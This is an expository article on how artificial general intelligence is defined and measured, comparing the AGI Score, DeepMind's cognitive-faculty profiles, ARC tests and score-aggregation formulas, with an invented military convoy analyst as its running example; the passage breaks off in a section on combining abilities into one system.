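# Artificial general intelligence as one system for many cognitive tasks, with military analysis as the example

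## Artificial general intelligence and the terms needed to discuss it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, such as reading, calculating, planning or guessing what another person intends. Researchers disagree about the threshold. Some would accept a system as good as an ordinary adult at most of these tasks, while others want one that equals the best people at all of them. Researchers usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, which is built for one task or one family of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam.

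A program that plans road journeys shows how a narrow system differs from a general one. It stores the roads as a network, with a travel time for each stretch, and finds the quickest route faster than any human navigator could. But if a villager reports that a bridge on the route is down, the program cannot use the report until a person has read it, decided whether to believe it and removed the bridge from the network. A military analyst does all of that routinely. The analyst also notices that two other reports come from the same source, asks for a new photograph, and tells a commander which road to take and how far to trust the advice. An AI system that could do the analyst's whole job might still fall short of AGI, since people also do other cognitive work, such as drafting contracts and teaching children to read. But the job draws on so many abilities that it is a good sample of the cognitive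 work people do.

### The convoy assignment

In an invented example, a supply convoy must cross a river valley within two days, and an armed group may block the road. The analyst must give the commander a recommendation based on maps, aerial photographs, a weather forecast, a list of the vehicles and a stack of reports of uneven quality.

The work begins with terrain analysis: working out how ground, water, vegetation, buildings and weather affect movement, observation and shelter. Threat assessment means judging who could do harm, whether they intend to, how likely it is and how serious it would be. From both, the analyst helps to draw up courses of action, the candidate plans that a commander compares before deciding. Between them these jobs require many kinds of thinking:

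- reading maps and photographs, and picturing the ground from the driver's seat or from a hillside above the road;
- arithmetic and physical reasoning, such as whether a loaded truck is too heavy for a bridge or how fast the river rises after rain;
- understanding written reports, some of them vague or badly translated;
- weighing evidence, including whether three reports of a roadblock are really one rumour;
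- working out what the armed group wants and how it would react to seeing the convoy;
- putting a probability on an attack;
- planning in order and against a deadline, with a fallback if the first crossing fails;
- remembering what Monday's report contained and revising the picture when Tuesday's contradicts it;
- recognising a gap in one's own knowledge and asking someone to fill it;
- explaining the result to a commander who has ten minutes.

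### Where the term came from

Military analysis was among the first examples given of what AGI would do. The earliest known use of the term is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which is mostly about molecular machines that copy themselves and could let rival states build huge arsenals in days. Late in the paper, Gubrud argues that artificial intelligence could also lead to this arms race, because software that replaces people in factories and headquarters does not tire or resist orders.

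Gubrud's definition has three conditions. The systems must rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed". They must be able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge". And they must be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Gubrud's examples include managing a mine, flying an aircraft, and "analyzing intelligence data or planning a battle".

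Some later quotations omit the military part. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) gives the last condition as "any phase of operations", with no ellipsis to mark the cut. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that evaluates AI models, correctly quotes the longer original wording. The missing words matter because "operations" alone could mean almost any activity, whereas Gubrud had in mind work in which one can check whether a machine has taken over from a person.

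Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, criticise the definition for a different reason. They argue that it compares machines with the brain's complexity, when it should focus on the tasks a system can do. This criticism is fair to make of the first condition, but Gubrud added that the systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they can replace human brains in the work.

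The term reached computer scientists through a book title. Early in the 2000s, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper, and Goertzel learned of it only some years later. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, dates the suggestion to "2002 or so", whereas Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* dates the start of work on the book to 2001, which fits either account.

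In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that after the chess computer Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov, some researchers used the new name to criticize their field for focusing too narrowly on single tasks. In the same article, Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" for everyone else's research and points out that the supposedly frivolous work on games later helped the field.

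Early definitions also included requirements that most later ones omit. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a program that solves complex problems in many domains, "controls itself autonomously", and has its own thoughts and feelings. Most later definitions also omit physical skill. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had predicted a machine that could "grease a car", but robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry. According to Mitchell, AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. That definition covers the work of the convoy's analyst but not that of the mechanic who keeps the trucks running.

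### Definitions in current use

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, uses the term for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work with economic value. Economic value is a rough yardstick, but Morris and colleagues object that some parts of intelligence have no clear price, and that a capable system may never earn anything because law or custom keeps it out of use. Both problems arise in a military headquarters. Armies pay their analysts, so the job counts as economically valuable, but a salary is a poor measure of the value of a warning that keeps a convoy out of an ambush. An army might also bar a capable system from the planning room. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published principles that put less weight on AGI than the charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

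Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and others, sets a high bar for AGI. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner quotes his definition as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can". He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", which a system would pass if it had learned only what people knew in 1911 and could work out general relativity. In October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) traces the forecast to an interview in *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*.

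Legg uses two thresholds. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the entire range of human thought, up to creating new scientific theories and symphonies. In a December 2025 interview, covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg expected full AGI to follow minimal AGI by three to six years. Two people who agree about every model and test result could therefore differ by years on when AGI arrives if they use different thresholds. The convoy assignment falls between the two, because most adults could not do it without training, but it does not require exceptional ability.

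Other sources set different thresholds for AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg also co-authored, uses the term for median human level on most cognitive tasks. METR reserves it for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that last months. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, equates AGI with superintelligence, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive abilities of humans" in every domain that matters. Genewein and colleagues clearly distinguish AGI from superintelligence, which they define as outperforming large groups of human experts at virtually everything. An officer who learned the term from the Marine Corps article could hear "AGI" in a briefing and picture something far more capable than a competent analyst.

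### Breadth, proficiency and autonomy

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for three separate quantities. Cognitive breadth is the range of thinking tasks a system can do. Proficiency is how well it does a given task compared with people. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person directing or approving each step.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated the three in a scheme called "Levels of AGI". They rate proficiency, which they call "performance", from 0 to 5 and record separately whether a system is narrow or general. The table gives their scale with some of their examples. They have since renamed Level 4, which was originally "Virtuoso".

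| Level | Proficiency | Narrow examples | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not applicable | calculator software | people doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | none |
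| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | grammar checkers | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo (which plays the board game Go) | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

From Level 2 upwards, the ratings compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that reads terrain is compared with people who can read terrain. A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on a few. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level, but its mathematics and factual accuracy kept it at Emerging overall. That rating is now out of date, and by June 2026 Genewein and colleagues considered current models superhuman in many respects, though still not general enough to be AGI.

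The scheme does not specify which tasks make up "most cognitive tasks" or what share of them a system must pass, as its creators acknowledge. Whether a system counts as "general" is therefore a matter of judgement. Later attempts to fill this gap draw on psychologists' categories of human ability.

For the convoy, a lack of breadth is easy to spot because everyone knows the route planner can't assess the armed group's intentions. Low proficiency is harder to spot, because a system that attempts every part of the assignment at the level of an untrained person will still produce a complete and tidy plan, even if it contains a bad guess about the depth of a ford. The commander needs to know how the system compares with trained analysts on each part.

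Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues, describes six levels of autonomy, from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but designers and users can still choose a lower one. The same software might summarise reports when the analyst asks, work through rival plans with the analyst as an equal partner, or send the movement order to the drivers itself. It would understand the valley equally well in each case, but the consequences of a mistake would differ. If OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous" is read literally, a system that planned superbly but waited for human approval would not count as AGI, whereas waiting would not affect its rating under Levels of AGI.

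Some critics reject the idea of generality altogether. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, doubt that humans are truly general and want AI to specialise. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, "artificial or natural", because different problems call for different and sometimes conflicting abilities. Pennachin and Goertzel, who spread the term, had conceded much of this from the start. They wrote that human intelligence is "not all that general", and noted that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract and much better in familiar social settings. The objection counts against any definition that demands unlimited generality. It is weaker against definitions that compare how broad systems are, since an analyst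 plainly has more breadth than a route planner. It also leaves open whether a commander would be better served by one broad system or by several specialised ones.

### Models, harnesses and jagged profiles

Most of the systems now in dispute have a generative model at their core, which learns the patterns of its training data and uses them to produce text, images, sound or actions. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory files and permission to act. The model and harness together make up the system, which is what an analyst uses. A model with a mapping tool in its harness can measure a slope that it would otherwise have to guess. For reasons like this, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the system as a whole.

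A jagged profile is a pattern of abilities far above human level in some areas and below it in others. Toner blames this jaggedness for the trouble with the term AGI. If AI had advanced evenly, it might have met all the rival definitions at about the same time. Today's systems meet some and miss others by a wide margin. As a result, serious people announced in 2025 and again in 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was a decade away. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, calls current AI "impressively general, but not yet AGI". Toner would prefer that people drop the term and name the particular milestone they mean.

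In the convoy assignment, a jagged system might translate forty reports in a minute and get every travel time right, but mistake one bank of the river for the other in a photograph. An analyst who knows about this weakness can catch the mistake by checking the photographs again. If nobody has tested for it, the error goes into the plan.

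## How human cognitive breadth is divided, tested and scored

Nobody will know in advance that a system confuses the two banks of a river unless somebody thinks to test for it. Psychologists have spent more than a century listing mental abilities in order to test people, and two groups of researchers have recently adapted that work to AI. One group adds ten scores into a single percentage. The other, at Google DeepMind, wants to keep the scores separate and compare each with the results of a sample of adults.

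### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability, g, underlies performance on all of them. In a typical set of tests, one general factor accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). More specific abilities could account for much of the rest.

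Psychologists use factor analysis to look for distinct cognitive abilities. They give many people many tests and search for groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. Suppose people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads are usually also good at picturing how a sheet of paper will fold, but only slightly better than others at spelling. Then the two visual tests probably draw on an ability that spelling does not need.

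The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, merges the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn with John Carroll's survey of many such studies. Of its three levels, general intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) are in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as scanning a scene for a target, are at the bottom. The psychologist Kevin McGrew's version has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and several kinds of movement. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists all 16.

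### Ten domains and one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The definition uses CHC because it rests on decades of test results and almost all major clinical intelligence tests had moved towards it by the 2000s. McGrew co-wrote the paper.

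The "AGI Score" has ten domains worth ten points each, and a score of 100% means AGI. It leaves out touch and motor skills because it is meant to assess the mind, not sensors or limbs. It also treats storing things in long-term memory and retrieving them as separate domains, while McGrew lists them as one ability. The table gives a sample task for each domain and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

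| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out the chance that one of several dice shows a six | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities, only some of which have direct flights between them | 0 | 7 |
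| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a draft novel read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the flat shape that will not fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
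| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's scores are even more uneven within the domains. It earned all four points for transcribing speech and none for rhythm or musical judgement. It earned half the points for interpreting images and none for reasoning about them, which includes mentally rotating and folding shapes. In on-the-spot reasoning, it earned full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), half marks for finding the rule behind a pattern, and none for adapting to a rule that changes without warning. In retrieval, it produced ideas fluently but scored zero out of four for avoiding invented facts. A typical test question for this is what strategy Napoleon used in his South African campaign, which never took place.

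Both models scored zero for storage because neither could reliably keep what it learned from one session to the next. An analyst with that weakness would read Monday's report on the valley, use it well and forget it by Tuesday. Users can work around this by putting old material back into the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not count that as storage.

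Graders award points by checking a system against written task descriptions, some of which set a pass mark on an existing test. For the science points, a system must get the top mark on American Advanced Placement exams, which secondary-school pupils take for university credit. The top mark in one subject out of physics, chemistry and biology earns one point, and the top mark in two earns the maximum of two points. A mark of at least 4 out of 6 on essays from the exam for US graduate schools earns all three writing points. The rules on tools vary by task. For example, graders turn off web search for common-sense questions but allow it for current affairs.

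Two features of the grading affect how to interpret the 57% score. A perfect score requires mastery of every domain, which the authors acknowledge most people with a degree would not achieve. The smallest step in the published scores is one point, or a tenth of a domain, so a system with very little of an ability gets the same zero as a system with none.

The scores also describe old models. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still used the 2025 figures. Todd did not score the later GPT-5.4, but guessed that in a suitable harness it would do better, especially on memory, without reaching 100%. The 57% score should therefore not be read as a measure of the systems of late 2026.

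### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues published DeepMind's list in March 2026. They thought earlier efforts, including the AGI Score, did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. They drew their categories broadly from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, without adopting CHC's structure.

Eight of their faculties are basic:

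- perception, taking in information from images, sound or text;
- generation, producing speech, text, movements or computer commands;
- attention, focusing on what matters and noticing when something else starts to matter;
- learning, acquiring knowledge or skill from experience, study or instruction;
- memory, keeping information over time and finding it again;
- reasoning, drawing valid conclusions;
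- metacognition, knowing and monitoring one's own thinking;
- executive functions, which include planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking.

Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each require several of the basic faculties at once. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They admit that researchers still need to show how strongly each faculty affects practical work.

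The test protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty, in several formats and at several levels of difficulty. The tasks should be held out, meaning developers have never seen them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Second, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the population, except that everyone in it has at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). Third, testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty.

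The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. A system could beat 95% of people at reasoning and only 20% at social cognition, and the profile would show both. A system that passed the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty. They prefer that threshold to beating the best person in the sample, because one person's top score is a statistically unreliable benchmark. They also want each result to include an estimate of its uncertainty, since a generative model can give very different answers to the same question.

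The framework is still mainly a plan. The paper's profiles describe three hypothetical systems, and good tests did not exist for many of the listed faculties. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing.

Some of those gaps will be hard to fill because a test of one faculty usually involves others. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), two language models rated how much each test question required each of 18 capabilities. Their ratings for attention did not agree well enough to use, so the researchers dropped attention from the analysis.

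### What each list leaves out

The lists overlap a good deal, but they differ greatly in how much they emphasize the abilities an analyst needs. The next table shows where some parts of the convoy assignment would fall.

| Part of the assignment | Closest test in the AGI Score | DeepMind faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting aerial photographs | image perception, 4 points; visual reasoning, 2 points | perception |
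| Working out what the armed group wants | theory of mind, 2 points | social cognition |
| Ordering the steps against a deadline | planning, 1 point | executive functions |
| Remembering Monday's report on Tuesday | long-term memory storage, 10 points | memory |
| Picking the one relevant report out of forty | no separate test | attention |
| Recognising a gap in one's own knowledge | avoiding invented facts, 4 points | metacognition |

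A system could fail every test of planning and theory of mind and still have an AGI Score of 97%. That system would be little help in judging how the armed group might react to a convoy. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that other domains also test social skill, such as by having a system recognise an emotion in a face, but social cognition has no score of its own.

Metacognition is also more prominent in DeepMind's list, and some evidence supports this emphasis. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compared language models with three groups of people on 13 cognitive functions. The best model beat all three groups on nine of them, but the leading models lagged in metacognition and self-awareness. An AI analyst with that profile might assess the roadblock reports well but misjudge how far to trust its own assessment.

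The AGI Score covers some abilities that DeepMind's list leaves out or places under other headings. Speed is one of its ten domains, whereas Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Reading, writing and mathematics take up two more domains, while DeepMind puts reading under perception and knowledge of science and mathematics under memory. The AGI Score also tests fluency, for example by asking for unusual uses for an object, which psychologists often associate with creativity. Burnell and colleagues decided against a creativity faculty because people disagree about which new ideas are good, though they test related abilities such as flexible thinking.

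Neither list covers smell or touch in any detail, although DeepMind's includes control of a body or robot. The ten faculties also leave out what Burnell and colleagues call propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Two systems with identical profiles could differ in how readily they risk using a bridge that may be unsafe. This is one reason Burnell and colleagues say that a cognitive profile cannot replace tests of the actual job.

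### Intelligence as efficient learning

Both lists mostly cover what a system can do when tested, with less on how much training it needed. The AI researcher François Chollet criticized this approach in 2019. In Krakauer's summary, Chollet objected that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. He would measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start and how much practice it had.

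Two systems might predict roadblocks in the valley equally well, even though one learned from ten thousand reports on this armed group and the other from only twenty. They would get the same score on a test of skill. By Chollet's standard, the second system is far more intelligent, and it would probably cope better if the group changed its methods.

The AGI Score only partly protects against this problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits it with fixing its ten domains in advance, so nobody can drop inconvenient domains after seeing the results. But the score does not require a system to carry its abilities over to new conditions.

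Chollet designed his own tests, the ARC-AGI series, to reward that. In the early editions, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no prior training can solve every task in the second edition. The third edition consists of small video games, some of them secret, in which players may have to discover the goal as well as the rules, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the third edition, depending on the harness, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

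Hendrycks and colleagues treat ARC as part of on-the-spot reasoning, one of their ten domains, so they disagree with Chollet more about how much weight to give it than about whether to include it. Chollet's measure is also hard to interpret in practice, because a high score is evidence of efficient learning only if the system has not already practised on thousands of similar puzzles, and outsiders rarely know what a company used in training. For a convoy that leaves in two days, the skill a system already has matters more than how it got it. Over a long deployment in unfamiliar country, how efficiently a system learns would become more important.

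### Whether human tests work on machines

A person's intelligence test score is informative because psychologists have calibrated the test on many other people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving such a test to a language model with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may well display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

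They express the problem with a standard model of test scores:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the score on question $i$, and $\xi$ is the ability the test is supposed to measure. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the question reflects that ability, the constant $\alpha_i$ sets the question's baseline score, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise. A fair comparison between two groups requires measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same $\xi$ have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. If the loadings differ between people and models, equal scores do not show equal ability.

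Most people answer a question about rotating a shape by picturing the shape, so a correct answer suggests that they could also picture a valley from the far hillside. A model might earn the same point by matching the question to its training data, and its score might then be no evidence that it could work out the view of the valley.

Sühr and colleagues give an example from personality tests, where people's average scores lie near the middle of a five-point scale. Many questions come in opposed pairs, such as one about being talkative and one about being quiet, and the scorer reverses the scale for one of them. A model that gives the same answer to every question therefore also scores near the middle, like an average person, even though its answers give no information about a personality.

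Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested a similar inference by experiment. Centaur is a language model trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices so well that its developers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of a well-known learning task, without training them on it. Some fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did. Matching people's answers is therefore poor evidence that a machine reaches them the way people do.

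This objection weakens some claims more than others. Burnell and colleagues say they measure what a system accomplishes, not how. They expect some human faculties to matter less in machines and some machine abilities to have no human equivalent. They therefore do not need a model to picture the valley as a person would, but they still need its success on test questions to predict its success on other visual tasks. A difference in loadings would undermine that prediction.

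Hendrycks and colleagues are more open to this objection, because they want to find out whether AI systems possess "the underlying CHC narrow abilities that humans have". Their main argument for CHC is its record in tests of people. To address a related worry, they treat any particular set of questions as only partial evidence that a system can do a task, and tell graders to use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a system to pass by luck or narrow preparation, but it does not establish that abilities divide up in a model as they do in a person. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both this paper and the one by Sühr and colleagues.

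Researchers can check whether cognitive abilities divide into domains in AI models by running factor analysis on models instead of people. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, discusses a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models and 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, much as Spearman found with people. But the analysis did not produce interpretable factors for the four broad abilities that the researchers looked for beneath the general factor. At least in that sample, there was good evidence for something like g, but little for the kind of division into domains on which the AGI Score relies.

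Krakauer points out that newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and that most models learn from much the same internet text. Either fact could explain the general factor, because it would make scores rise together without any shared mechanism of thought. Krakauer also found that the factor seems to be weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and for 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The last group contained only four models, so this result is tentative.

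Reynolds suggests a more modest use for CHC that still works despite these problems. Testers can use it as a checklist to avoid testing one familiar skill repeatedly, without assuming that machines have the same mental structure as people. A zero for memory storage is then a useful warning, even if "long-term memory" is the wrong name for whatever the model lacks. Before relying on a high score, testers would have to show that it predicts performance on the work in question.

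A high score can also be misleading because many tests are public. If the questions or close copies of them appear in a model's training data, the model can succeed from memory. Hendrycks and colleagues tell graders to reword questions and try new ones of the same kind, while Burnell and colleagues would keep the questions secret. Secrecy gives better protection but prevents outsiders from judging the quality of the questions, so the DeepMind protocol calls for an independent audit. With the AGI Score, anyone can inspect the tasks and repeat the grading, but two graders may reach different totals.

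### Combining ten scores into one

A total score depends on how much each domain counts, even if every domain score is sound. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally to encourage breadth, and they accept that other weights could be just as reasonable. Equal weighting is not fully neutral, because dividing the list differently changes the weights. GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 61% if long-term memory were one domain, as in McGrew's list, and its two memory scores were averaged. Counting every question equally is no more neutral. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts almost six times as much in a plain average.

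Points in different domains may also be hard to compare. Reynolds asks whether gaining five points in one domain is as much of an improvement as gaining five in another, and scoring both from 0 to 100 does not settle this. DeepMind's percentiles are easier to interpret because each gives the share of people the system beats, but they do not show how much each faculty matters.

A bigger choice than the weights is compensability, which means how far strength in one ability is allowed to offset weakness in another. An ordinary average allows it completely: ten extra points in mathematics make up for ten lost in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence should require adequate ability in every essential domain, and uses a family of averages that can be made more or less forgiving. This is the generalized mean:

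$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the domain scores, and $p$ controls compensability. The formula raises each score to the power $p$, averages the results and raises that average to the power $1/p$. With $p = 1$ the result is the arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, because it would divide by zero, but as $p$ approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the scores. With $p = -1$ the result is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score.

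The table shows the results of the four rules for three sets of scores. The first belongs to a hypothetical system that scores 90 for reading reports and 10 for reading photographs. The second is GPT-5's ten scores on a scale of 0 to 100: 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The third is GPT-5's scores with memory storage raised from 0 to 30, a change Fourati uses to imagine a successor.

| Rule | $p$ | Scores of 90 and 10 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with storage at 30 |
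|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 50 | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 30 | 0, or about 10 or 15 with a floor | 54 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 18 | 0 | 49 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 10 | 0 | 30 |

The odd entry for GPT-5's geometric mean comes from its score of zero in one domain. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces any score below 0.000001 with 0.000001, but the result then depends on the scale. On a scale of 0 to 100, the nine other scores multiply to about 7.26 × 10¹⁵. Multiplying by the floor gives 7.26 × 10⁹, and the tenth root of that is 9.7, or about 10%. On a scale of 0 to 1, the nine scores multiply to 0.00726, the floor reduces that to 7.26 × 10⁻⁹, and the tenth root is 0.153, or about 15%. GPT-5's performance is the same in both calculations, but the floor is a hundred times higher relative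 to a scale of 0 to 1 than to a scale of 0 to 100.

Fourati states the main formula on the 0–100 scale but uses the 0–1 scale in an appendix. The published geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 fits the 0–1 scale, given that Fourati works from a total of 58% rather than the 57% in the current table.

Neither floor is the right one. Each tenfold reduction in the floor lowers the geometric mean by about a fifth, so a small enough floor can bring it as close to zero as one likes. A larger floor of 1 on the 0–100 scale gives a mean of 39. The scores are too coarse to settle the choice, because their smallest step is a tenth of a domain. Hendrycks and colleagues print 0% for memory storage in their table but write "near 0%" in their discussion. Scoring that domain 1 instead of 0 raises the arithmetic mean by a tenth of a point and the geometric mean from 0 to 39.

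Fourati's headline figure is the average of $\mathrm{AGI}_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24% and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. The average is much less sensitive to the floor, and with the current profile it is about 23% on either scale.

The score on Fourati's measure depends heavily on the range of $p$, however. When a profile contains a zero, nearly all of the negative half of the range adds almost nothing to the score. A system with 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth would have an arithmetic mean of 90 but score below 40 on this measure. Whether that is too harsh depends on the missing ability. Having no memory storage would severely limit an assistant meant to work on a project for months, while a zero for speed might not matter to a user who can wait until morning for an answer.

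Fourati supports the lower figures by noting that they are closer to results on difficult reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved is a different quantity from an average of ten ability scores, and the test makers could have set easier or harder puzzles.

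Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the main complaint, warning that a system could score 90% overall and still be disabled by "amnesia". They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Fourati also accepts that no single number captures general intelligence and recommends showing how the result changes with $p$. Their assessments of GPT-5 are therefore closer than the scores of 58% and 24% suggest. Both describe a model with excellent mathematics and no lasting memory, but they differ over how much its mathematical ability should offset its lack of memory.

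No single formula for combining scores suits every use. Reynolds argues that adding up scores is acceptable for a general index but not when one kind of failure rules a system out. The convoy's commander can accept slow map reading if the analyst starts early, but perfect arithmetic cannot make up for putting the bridge on the wrong stretch of river. A more useful test for this assignment would set a minimum for each ability the plan depends on and ignore musical judgement.

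## When many abilities count as one system

A headquarters could set those minimums and meet them using separate programs to read photographs, translate reports and work out travel times. Whether the programs could together do an analyst's job depends on the information they share. If the photograph program detects a fallen bridge but the travel-time program never receives that information, the convoy will still drive to the bridge.

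### Four ways to combine abilities

One option is to train a single neural network to do everything with the same weights, the numbers adjusted during training. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt, DeepMind's Gato, which was trained on 604 tasks, including playing video games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Everything Gato takes in or produces is converted into tokens, the units of one long sequence. Text becomes word fragments numbered from 0 to 31,999, an image becomes squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and the force on a robot's joint becomes one of 1,024 numbered steps. To play a game, Gato receives a demonstration and the current screen, then produces its next move one token at a time. Software turns the tokens into a button press, and the new screen is added to the end of the sequence.

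In a network like this, the photographs, reports and vehicle list for the convoy would all be in one sequence, so no part would have to summarise them for another. Information would be lost mainly when the material didn't fit in the context window. Gato's window held 1,024 tokens, so a single photograph of 512 by 512 pixels would have filled it. Current models have far larger windows, but enough material will still exceed them.

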